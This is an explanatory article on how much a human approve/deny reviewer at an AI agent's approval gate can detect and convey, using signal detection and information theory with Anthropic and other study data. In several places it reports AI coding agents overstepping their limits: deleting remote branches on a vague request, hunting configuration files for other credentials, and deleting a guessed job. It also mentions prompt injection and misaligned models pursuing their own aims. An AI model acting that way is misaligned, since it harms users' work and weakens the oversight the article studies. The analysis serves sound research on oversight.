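# How much a binary approve or deny reviewer can distinguish

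## Approval gates and how a reviewer is measured

An approval gate is a point at which an AI agent must wait for a person to approve or deny its next action. In an incident from the log that the AI company Anthropic keeps for its coding agent, Claude Code, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, stored on the user's own machine (a local branch) or on a server that colleagues share (a remote one). The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them and issued a command to delete the ones that matched. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists this among the actions that an automated check should block, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches. With an approval gate at the same point, the user decides, and sees only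 a line of code and buttons to approve or deny it.

We want to know how well that user separates harmful commands from harmless ones, and how much the two buttons can convey. Psychologists developed a method for answering the first question in the 1950s, to score people trying to detect faint lights and tones. It applies to approval gates with little change.

### Agents, tool calls and gates

An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or querying databases. The model writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. The approval gate comes between the request and its execution, so the reviewer judges the call before it has any effect.

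The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before making the call, so that the user can stop a data leak. Neither is compulsory, but most products have adopted some form of gate. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval of individual operations. Of the 21 systems, 16 set boundaries in advance, such as which folders an agent may touch, and 14 let users write standing rules.

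Other controls determine which actions reach the reviewer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs by default inside a sandbox, which limits what the agent can access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate approval policy that sets when the agent must stop and ask. Escalation means passing an action to a person instead of deciding it automatically.

Software is also starting to replace human reviewers. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends Codex's requests to a second agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, instead of approval prompts. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes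 changes to production systems themselves.

### The duty of human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses such as recruitment and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside this category. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that high-risk systems be designed so people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 14 does not require approval before every action. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent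 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a European Union amendment published in July 2026, sets the starting date as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 14 sets no numerical standard for effective oversight. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) call oversight effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using a system. They propose to study it with signal detection theory, the psychologists' method mentioned above, which requires deciding what the reviewer is supposed to detect.

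### Four causes of a harmful action

Anthropic sorts dangerous actions into four groups by cause. It attributes the branch deletion to the first, overeagerness, because the agent understood the goal and was trying to help but went further than the user would have allowed. In another case, an agent ran into an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Such overreach is hard to spot because each step looks like reasonable problem-solving. The second cause is an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as when an agent takes a shared resource for a test copy or a colleague's branch for its own. The third is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page and the agent follows those instead of the user's. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues an aim of its own.

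The same command to delete remote branches could come from an agent that is overeager, mistaken, prompt-injected or misaligned. A single "deny" is workable because Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action. But a denial doesn't indicate what should happen next, which depends on the cause. An overeager agent needs a narrower instruction, and a mistaken one needs correct information. After a prompt injection, someone should find the poisoned file. If the model is misaligned, the user should probably stop giving it access to anything that matters.

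Whether an action is harmful also depends on what the user wanted, which users rarely spell out. Wang and colleagues point to requests like "fix this bug", which leave open what the agent may do along the way. In Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user is the best available judge of intent, because the user knows which job was meant, but may be a poor judge of consequences. For example, the user may not know whether a remote branch holds a colleague's only copy of their work.

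Someone other than the reviewer has to decide which actions were harmful; otherwise reviewers would be grading their own decisions. Experimenters solve this by planting commands they know are dangerous. Records of ordinary use are harder to score. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real overeager actions, some of which came from sessions where an employee had denied the action. The set is a fair test for a classifier, but it would overstate the employees' accuracy because their denials helped select it.

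### Four outcomes and three rates

Once each action has a label, every decision falls into one of four cells. The names in brackets are standard in signal detection theory, as in the primer in *Beyond detection rate*. A harmful action is the "signal" and denying an action means reporting a signal, so approving a harmless action is a "correct rejection".

| | Reviewer denies | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
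| Harmful action | Catch (hit) | Miss |
| Harmless action | False alarm | Correct approval (correct rejection) |

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions the reviewer denies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer denies. Neither means much without the other, since a reviewer who denies everything has a perfect catch rate. Engineers often report the false-negative rate, which is one minus the catch rate.

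The base rate is the share of harmful actions among all the actions a reviewer sees. It doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill, but it affects any figure that combines the two rows of the table. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Suppose 3% of prompts were harmful. A flawless reviewer would approve 97% of all prompts, and so would a reviewer who denied 3% at random, but the random reviewer would catch only 3% of the harmful actions while the flawless one would catch them all.

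### Threshold and sensitivity

Signal detection theory assumes that each action raises some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful actions tend to raise more suspicion than harmless ones, but the amount varies within each group, forming two bell curves. The curves overlap because a routine deletion can look more alarming than a disastrous one. The reviewer denies any action that raises suspicion above a certain level, called the threshold or criterion.

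Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula, which in the terms used here is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a share of cases and gives the point on the standard bell curve that has that share below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the cases lie below the mean, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lie below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell harmful from harmless at all.

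The threshold has a measure too, called c:

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the two curves, positive when the reviewer is reluctant to deny, and negative when the reviewer denies readily.

Ana and Ben are two hypothetical reviewers. For both, harmless actions have a mean score of 0 and harmful actions have a mean score of 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Ana denies any action that scores above 1, while Ben denies only those that score above 2.

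| | Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 84% | 16% | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 0 − (−2) = 2 | 1 |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but which of them looks better depends on whether one counts harmful actions approved or harmless actions blocked. If each reviews 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, Ana stops about 17 of the harmful ones and blocks about 155 harmless ones, while Ben stops 10 and blocks about 22. Ben is right in 97% of his decisions and Ana in 84%, but a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right in 98%. Stanislaw and Todorov warn against using the proportion of correct answers because it mixes sensitivity with the readiness to answer one way.

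Radiologists had the same confusion in the 1940s, when colleagues read the same X-ray differently and could not explain why. Part of the cause was that they used different thresholds. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists were then told to read all the images with a low threshold first, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

Anthropic's classifier has the same two-step design. A fast first stage, instructed to err toward blocking, missed 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. A slower second stage then reasoned about whatever the first had flagged. Together, the two stages missed 17% of the overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls. By the formula, d′ is about 2.9 for the first stage alone and 3.6 for the pair, while c rises from about −0.1 to 0.8. The second stage raised the threshold for blocking and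 also made the check better at distinguishing overeager actions from ordinary ones. If only the threshold had changed, the check would have caught about 59% of the overeager actions at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but it caught 83%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test included only 52 overeager actions.

d′ has its own weak points. It is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no answers cannot test this. Graded ratings can, because each step of the scale acts as a separate threshold and yields its own pair of rates. The formula also breaks down at the extremes, since z(0) and z(1) are infinite. This matters at a gate where harmful actions are few and a reviewer may well miss all of them. A common repair adds 0.5 to the number of catches and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of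 actions of each kind, before working out the rates.

The distinction is still useful despite these flaws, because the remedies differ. Telling Ben to be stricter would move him toward Ana's results. Giving the same advice to a reviewer with a d′ near 0 would increase both correct denials and false alarms, but the reviewer would be no better at telling good actions from bad ones. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study in which language models act as the overseers, bases its hypotheses on this distinction. A long, rigorous-looking record of an AI's work might make errors harder to catch, which would lower d′, or it might make the overseer more likely to reject good and bad work alike, which would shift c.

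### What the reviewer can tell apart and what the answer can express

Sensitivity, d′, depends on both the reviewer and what the reviewer can see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates whether the relevant cues are accessible from whether the person detects them. In the branch deletion example, d′ falls if the command contains only a pattern, with no list of the branches it matches, because even the most careful user has little information to judge by. It also falls if the list is there but the user skims past it after a long run of harmless requests, a decline in scrutiny known as approval fatigue.

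The answer format, meaning the set of replies open to the reviewer, also limits how much the reviewer can convey. A reviewer who is almost sure that an action is safe and one who has serious doubts but stays just under their threshold for denying it both press "approve", so the system can't distinguish them. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a reply reveals about whether the action was harmful. Some gates add a "don't ask again" button, which settles future requests but conveys nothing more about the present one.

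A better screen can raise d′ without changing the buttons, and a rating scale can collect more information from a reviewer whose d′ has not changed. Even with perfect sensitivity, a reviewer with two buttons can only approve or deny. For example, a user may see exactly what is wrong with the delete command and want to delete the old local branches but keep the remote ones. Pressing "deny" stops the command without specifying which branches to delete instead.

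## How much information one approve or deny answer carries

An approval gate with two buttons allows two replies, so each reply can carry at most one bit of information. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, used "bit" for the amount of information that a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store. Most replies at an approval gate carry far less than a bit because harmful actions are usually rare, which leaves little uncertainty for a reply to remove, and because reviewers make mistakes.

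### Entropy and the one-bit ceiling

Information in Shannon's sense is a reduction in uncertainty. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) builds this measure from the surprisal of a single event, which is −log₂ p for an event of probability p. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and an event that is certain has a surprisal of 0. Because of the logarithm, the surprisals of independent events add up, so two heads in a row, which have a probability of 1/4, have a surprisal of 2 bits.

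Entropy is the average surprisal over all the possible outcomes. For a question with two outcomes, of probability p and 1 − p, it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An approve or deny answer carries an average of 1 bit when the probability p of one of the two answers is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.1, and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. The average is so low at p = 0.01 because the rare answer, which carries 6.6 bits, comes up only once in a hundred times, and the common answer carries just 0.014 bits.

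Before the reviewer answers, the uncertainty about whether an action is harmful is the entropy of the base rate of harmful actions. An answer can't remove more than that on average, so when 1% of actions are harmful, even a flawless reviewer conveys only 0.08 bits per answer.

Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the uncertainty about the action before the answer minus the average uncertainty that remains after it. Shannon's definitions allow the same quantity to be worked out from the other side:

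I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the answer, or how hard it is to predict whether the reviewer will approve or deny. H(Y|X) is how hard the answer is to predict once you know whether the action is harmful, and this remaining unpredictability is noise. A reviewer who tosses a coin conveys nothing because H(Y) and H(Y|X) are both 1 bit. A reviewer who approves everything also conveys nothing, because H(Y) is 0.

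With a base rate b, a catch rate C and a false-alarm rate F, the two terms are

H(Y) = h(bC + (1 − b)F)

H(Y|X) = b × h(C) + (1 − b) × h(F)

The difference reaches one bit only if half the actions are harmful and the reviewer makes no errors. (A reviewer who got every case backwards would score the same, because anyone who knew this could reverse the answers.)

Researchers have used this method in medicine and computer security. According to *Fifty years of Shannon information theory*, Good and Card described the patient and doctor as a communication channel in 1971. In *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues applied the idea to software that raises an alarm when it detects an attack on a network. They divided the mutual information by H(X) so that a perfect detector scores 1 at any base rate.

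### A worked example

A reviewer might deny 13.6% of dangerous commands (the catch rate) and 3% of safe ones (the false-alarm rate). The catch rate comes from an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers denied 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The false-alarm rate is a stand-in, because 3% is the share of all permission prompts, safe or dangerous, that ordinary Claude Code users deny. Those users are also a different population from the paid testers.

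The reviewer's sensitivity is

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

The threshold measure c is about 1.5, which indicates a strong reluctance to deny.

At a 50% base rate, the reviewer denies 8.3% of all actions, the midpoint between 13.6% and 3%. The calculation is then

H(Y) = h(0.083) = 0.413

H(Y|X) = 0.5 × h(0.136) + 0.5 × h(0.03) = 0.5 × 0.574 + 0.5 × 0.194 = 0.384

I(X;Y) = 0.413 − 0.384 = 0.029 bits

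At a 1% base rate, the reviewer denies 3.1% of all actions:

H(Y) = h(0.0311) = 0.1997

H(Y|X) = 0.01 × 0.574 + 0.99 × 0.194 = 0.1982

I(X;Y) = 0.1997 − 0.1982 = 0.0015 bits

| Base rate | Bits from a flawless reviewer | Bits from this reviewer | Chance of harm after an approval | Chance of harm after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.029 | 47% | 82% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.013 | 9.0% | 33% |
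| 1% | 0.08 | 0.0015 | 0.89% | 4.4% |

In the last row's case, if 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the reviewer denies about 14 of them, along with 297 of the harmless ones. Harmful actions then make up 0.89% of the approved actions (86 of 9,689) and 4.4% of the denied ones (about 14 of 311), compared with 1% of all actions.

Almost all of the information comes from the denials. By Benish's formula for the information in a single result, a denial at this base rate provides about 0.045 bits. That is roughly 500 times as much as an approval, the reviewer's usual answer, which provides about 0.00009 bits.

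These figures depend on a 3% false-alarm rate borrowed from the overall denial rate of a different population. The overall rate includes denials of harmful actions, but this matters little when such actions are rare. At a 1% base rate, an overall denial rate of 3% would imply a false-alarm rate of 2.9%. The difference in population matters more, because people testing software for pay may deny harmless commands more or less often than people working on their own projects. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, d′ would be 1.2 and an answer at a 1% base rate would carry 0.0033 bits. If it were 10%, d′ would be 0.2 and the answer would carry 0.0001 bits. The chance of harm after an approval would hardly change, at 0.87% with the lower false-alarm rate and 0.96% with the higher one.

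### Why later processing cannot add what is missing

An answer is one link in a chain. The action has some real effect, the reviewer forms an impression of it, the impression leads to a click, and software does something with the click. The data-processing inequality applies to any chain X → Y → Z in which Z depends on X only through Y:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

A program that takes in only a reviewer's answers cannot output more information about the actions than those answers contain. Anyone with the same answers could produce such output themselves, rolling dice for any random numbers the program uses. A log that records "approved by a human" beside each action is therefore no better evidence of safety than the reviewer's clicks.

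*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models human feedback as a two-stage chain of this kind. What a person wants shapes their judgement, which then shapes the feedback they give. Information can be lost at either stage. In the branch deletion example, a screen that doesn't list the branches limits the user's judgement, and the two buttons limit what the user can pass on.

Benish calculates the second kind of loss for a medical test in which 20% of patients are sick and the results of sick and healthy patients form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. The exact result provides 0.106 bits of information on average. A result reported only as "positive" or "negative", using the best possible cutoff, provides 0.071 bits, about a third less. A reviewer loses information in the same way when reducing a degree of suspicion to "approve" or "deny".

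The inequality limits only how much information can be extracted from the answer itself. A clearer screen can give the reviewer a more accurate impression, and software can combine the answer with a new source of information, such as a trial run of the command or another person's opinion.

### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose that two people with the rates in the worked example review every action and that either can block it. If their errors are independent, a harmful action gets through only when both miss it:

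Catch rate = 1 − 0.864² = 25%

False-alarm rate = 1 − 0.97² = 6%

At a 1% base rate, 100 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. The pair would stop about 25 of them, up from 14, but would also block 585 harmless actions, up from 297. The outcome would carry 0.0028 bits of information, up from 0.0015. Keeping the two answers separate would raise this to 0.0030 bits, because two denials imply a 17% chance of harm and a single denial only 4%. Merging them into "blocked" discards that difference, and by the data-processing inequality, no further processing of the merged result can recover it.

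It is a strong assumption that reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose four-fifths of harmful actions look harmless to every reviewer, and each reviewer catches 68% of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 13.6% of all harmful actions, but two together catch only 18%, and no number of reviewers could catch more than 20%. Ten reviewers with the same individual catch rate but independent errors would catch 77%, though they would also block 26% of harmless actions.

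Some evidence suggests that people and software tend to miss the same commands. Anthropic ran its classifier on the planted commands that the testers saw, and it missed 116 of them. The testers denied only 6 of those 116, or 5%, but 15% of the commands that the classifier caught. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have denied about 16 of the 116. Letting either the tester or the classifier block a command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6%.

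Many hospitals have long had a second nurse check a drug before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The error rate was 29% lower with two, but the researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small absolute difference mattered clinically. Double-checking also spreads responsibility, so each nurse may check less carefully than they would alone.

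The two checks are also usually not independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. An approval gate would risk the same problem if it showed the second reviewer that a colleague had already approved.

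A second opinion is most useful when it draws on different evidence. Benish describes two tests for a blood clot in the leg. A clinical risk score provides 0.111 bits and a blood test provides 0.125, but together they provide 0.197 rather than the full sum of 0.236, because their information partly overlaps. Two tests can also provide more together than the sum of their separate contributions. In a hypothetical pair from Benish, one test provides 0.281 bits and the other 0.083, but together they provide 0.424. For the branch deletion, a useful second reviewer might be a colleague who knows what is on the remote branches, since the user already knows which branches they meant.

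### Bits and harm prevented

Shannon considered the meaning of a message irrelevant to the engineering problem of sending it. Benish gives the example of a patient with an even chance of survival. News that the patient died carries one bit, the same as news that a fair coin landed heads. Similarly, if losing a scratch file and losing a company's customer database both count as harmful at an approval gate, measuring the answer in bits does not distinguish between them.

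Expected loss does make that distinction, because it multiplies the number of each kind of error by the loss assigned to that kind. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses it to evaluate an automated guard that either lets an agent's action through or sends it to a person. Letting through the worst kind of action counts as a loss of 50, and stopping a safe one counts as a loss of 1. Turan chose these values and did not measure them, but they show how the calculation works for a human reviewer.

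Suppose a missed harmful action counts as a loss of 50 and a blocked harmless action as a loss of 1. If 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, the loss without a reviewer is 10 × 50 = 500. The reviewer from the worked example misses 8.64 harmful actions on average and blocks 29.7 harmless ones, for a loss of 8.64 × 50 + 29.7 = 462, which is 8% lower. If a miss counts as a loss of only 10, using the reviewer increases the total loss from 100 to 116. Each answer carries an average of 0.0015 bits in both cases.

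At a 1% base rate, this reviewer's answers are worth following only if a miss is between about 22 and 111 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, it is better to allow everything. Above it, even the approved actions are too risky to run, so it is better to block everything. Accounting for the reviewer's time, which this calculation leaves out, would narrow the range.

A reviewer whose answers carry more information can also produce a larger loss. Ana and Ben, the hypothetical reviewers with the same d′ of 2, differ in their error rates. Ana has a catch rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, while Ben's rates are 50% and 2.3%. At a 1% base rate, Ben's answers carry slightly more information, 0.0168 bits each against Ana's 0.0162. But if a miss counts as a loss of 50 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, Ben's total loss over 1,000 actions is 273 and Ana's is 236.

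Ben scores higher on this measure because harmless actions are so numerous that false alarms create most of the noise. Gu and colleagues give an example in which one event in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector misses 10% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless events. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% raises the share of uncertainty the detector removes from 14% to 31%, while cutting the miss rate to 1% instead raises it only to 18%.

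Gu and colleagues still prefer the information measure for comparing detectors because they consider estimates of damage in computer security often subjective. Good and Card had a similar reason for using information measures as substitutes for the value of a diagnosis. Their concern is fair, since few organisations could defend a ratio of 50 to 1 over one of 20 to 1. But choosing a reviewer by bits also weights misses against false alarms, without considering the damage each causes.

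A format that can carry more bits does not necessarily lead to better results. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested reports from a language model that judged other models' responses before those responses were revised. A score from 1 to 5 can carry up to 2.32 bits, yet revision with only that score gained 0.036, less than the 0.059 gained with no report.

### When one reviewer is better for every purpose

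Some reviewers can be compared without estimating how harmful misses and false alarms are. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every possible decision. By this standard, reviewer A is at least as good as reviewer B if someone relying on A's answers can always do at least as well as someone relying on B's, however harmful each kind of error is.

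This is the case exactly when B's answers are a "garbling" of A's, meaning that someone could imitate B by altering A's answers at random, without looking at the actions. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains the easy half of this theorem. Anyone who has A's answers can garble them and then decide as they would have with B's, so A's answers are never less useful than B's. The converse, that B's answers must be a garbling of A's if A's are at least as useful for every purpose, is much harder to prove.

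For reviewers who can only approve or deny, Blackwell's condition depends on two numbers per reviewer, the chance of harm after an approval and the chance of harm after a denial, both calculated at a 50% base rate. Reviewer A ranks above reviewer B if the chance of harm after A's approvals is no higher than after B's, and the chance after A's denials is no lower than after B's. The ranking then holds at every other base rate.

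| Reviewer | Chance of harm after an approval | Chance of harm after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 47% | 82% |
| Ana | 16% | 84% |
| Ben | 34% | 96% |

Ana and Ben both rank above the reviewer in the worked example. Ana's answers can be garbled to match the reviewer's rates by keeping a random 16% of her denials, turning the rest into approvals, and turning about one in 190 of her approvals into denials. This gives a catch rate of 13.6% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Ana is therefore at least as good as the reviewer, however missed catches and false alarms are weighted.

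Ana's approvals are stronger evidence of safety and Ben's denials are stronger evidence of harm, so which reviewer is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a 1% base rate of harm, Ana is better if a miss is more than about 39 times as bad as a false alarm.

Anthropic's two-stage classifier has a higher d′ than its first stage alone, but the first stage's approvals are more reassuring. At the thresholds Anthropic tested, which one is better depends on how harmful a miss is. If the bell-curve model holds, moving the two-stage classifier's threshold could make it better than the first stage for every purpose.

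If A ranks above B in Blackwell's ordering, A's answers carry at least as many bits of mutual information as B's, by the data-processing inequality. But Rauh and colleagues show that more bits do not guarantee a higher rank. In one of their examples, with three possible states of the world, a signal carrying about 0.66 bits yields an average payoff of 3/8, while a signal carrying 0.31 bits yields 1/2. The first signal is good at identifying a state in which every choice has a payoff of zero. Some of the bits in a reviewer's answers could likewise come from recognising actions for which a wrong answer would matter very little.

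Blackwell also proved that if two sources of information are independent, replacing one with a higher-ranked source makes the pair at least as useful for every purpose. This guarantee does not hold when reviewers share blind spots, so a strong reviewer who misses the same actions as the first may add less than a weaker one who notices different things.

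## How people perform when they review agents' actions one by one

The worked example's 13.6% catch rate comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. The company wanted to know whether its classifier was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic paid 1,053 developers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the developer's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then ran its classifier on the same commands.

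| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the gap between the testers and the classifier, which caught 89%.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat.

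This apparent approval fatigue could reflect a change in either sensitivity or threshold. Telling these apart requires the testers' false-alarm rate, which Anthropic did not publish but which could be calculated from their answers to the ordinary prompts. If testers denied 3% of harmless commands throughout, their d′ would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2, little better than guessing. If d′ instead stayed at 0.9 and they became more reluctant to deny anything, their false-alarm rate would have dropped from 3% to about 0.5%.

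The testers who saw the dangerous command late may also have differed from those who saw it early. Only testers with long sessions could reach 50 prompts, and some of them may have got there by clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the command or how many testers saw it late.

### Objections to the experiment

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The day after it published the results, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he readily believed a classifier beats constant requests for confirmation. He pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he asked for independent verification of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

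The choice of commands may have favoured the classifier, since a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than an overeager one that resembles the task. If so, 89% is too high as a general figure. But that wouldn't explain why 910 developers approved a command that was supposed to be obviously dangerous.

A more serious problem is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that three of their 18 interviewees paid less attention when an agent ran in a controlled environment. The testers worked in one, so people working on their own projects might catch more. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

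Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the 13.6% average could mean that every tester had roughly a one-in-seven chance of catching it, or that one tester in seven would catch nearly every such command and the others almost none. Trying to find the good reviewers and give them the dangerous work would help an organisation only if the second is true.

### Players who expected threats

People catch far more threats when they are looking for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

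The conditions were much more favourable to catching threats. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew that the goal was to spot them. They also readily blocked harmless commands. For example, 45% blocked a command that clears out old build files, and 59% blocked one that sets an internal source for software packages. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Some of the higher catch rate therefore came from a lower threshold for blocking. Wauters gives no overall false-alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated here either.

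The game suggests that many developers can recognise a dangerous command when they look closely. If so, much of the testers' failure was probably due to not looking closely. But even forewarned players missed 12% of plainly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine, and 35% of commands that opened files of stored credentials or otherwise went outside the task's scope. Miss rates rose again near the end of each run, although Wauters notes that players may have been rushing to beat the clock.

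### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gave the same figure in May and added that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. By August, the approval rate was 97%.

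Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone doesn't show this, because nobody knows what share of the prompts were harmful. The increase from 93% could mean that users became less careful, that the agent began proposing fewer bad actions, or that the two figures cover different groups of users.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so a general unwillingness to disagree with it does not explain the approval rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had written their own permission rules personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

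Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules covering interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python program can run almost any command. The share with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had switched off prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

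A reviewer can't catch an action that never reaches them. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and harmful actions are equally common in sessions with and without them, then a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the harmful actions they see catches only about 10% of all harmful actions. Standing rules would lower this further. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and links 80 of them to actions that ran without a prompt because users had switched prompts off rather than answer hundreds in a session.

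### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users turn on full automatic approval more often than beginners do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions use it in about 20% of them, and that the figure rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

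Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy as they gain experience. Beginners check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that legally requiring users to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The figures fit that interpretation, but they measure how often people interrupt, not how much harm this prevents. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Many of these interruptions steer the agent rather than stop a dangerous action. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

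Interrupting also happens only after the agent has started. That is fine for an edit the user can undo, but too late if the agent has already deleted a remote branch. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, which supports its case for most actions. But at that rate, an agent that makes 500 tool calls would take about four irreversible actions, and checking beforehand matters most for those.

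### Harm in manual and automated sessions

Anthropic also compared what happened in real sessions under each kind of review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

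Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of the manual ones and 2.4% of the automated ones contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is more realistic than the experiment because people were working on their own projects. But users chose their own mode. Someone about to change a live database has good reason to choose manual approval, as Anthropic advises. Manual sessions might therefore contain more serious harm simply because they involve more dangerous work.

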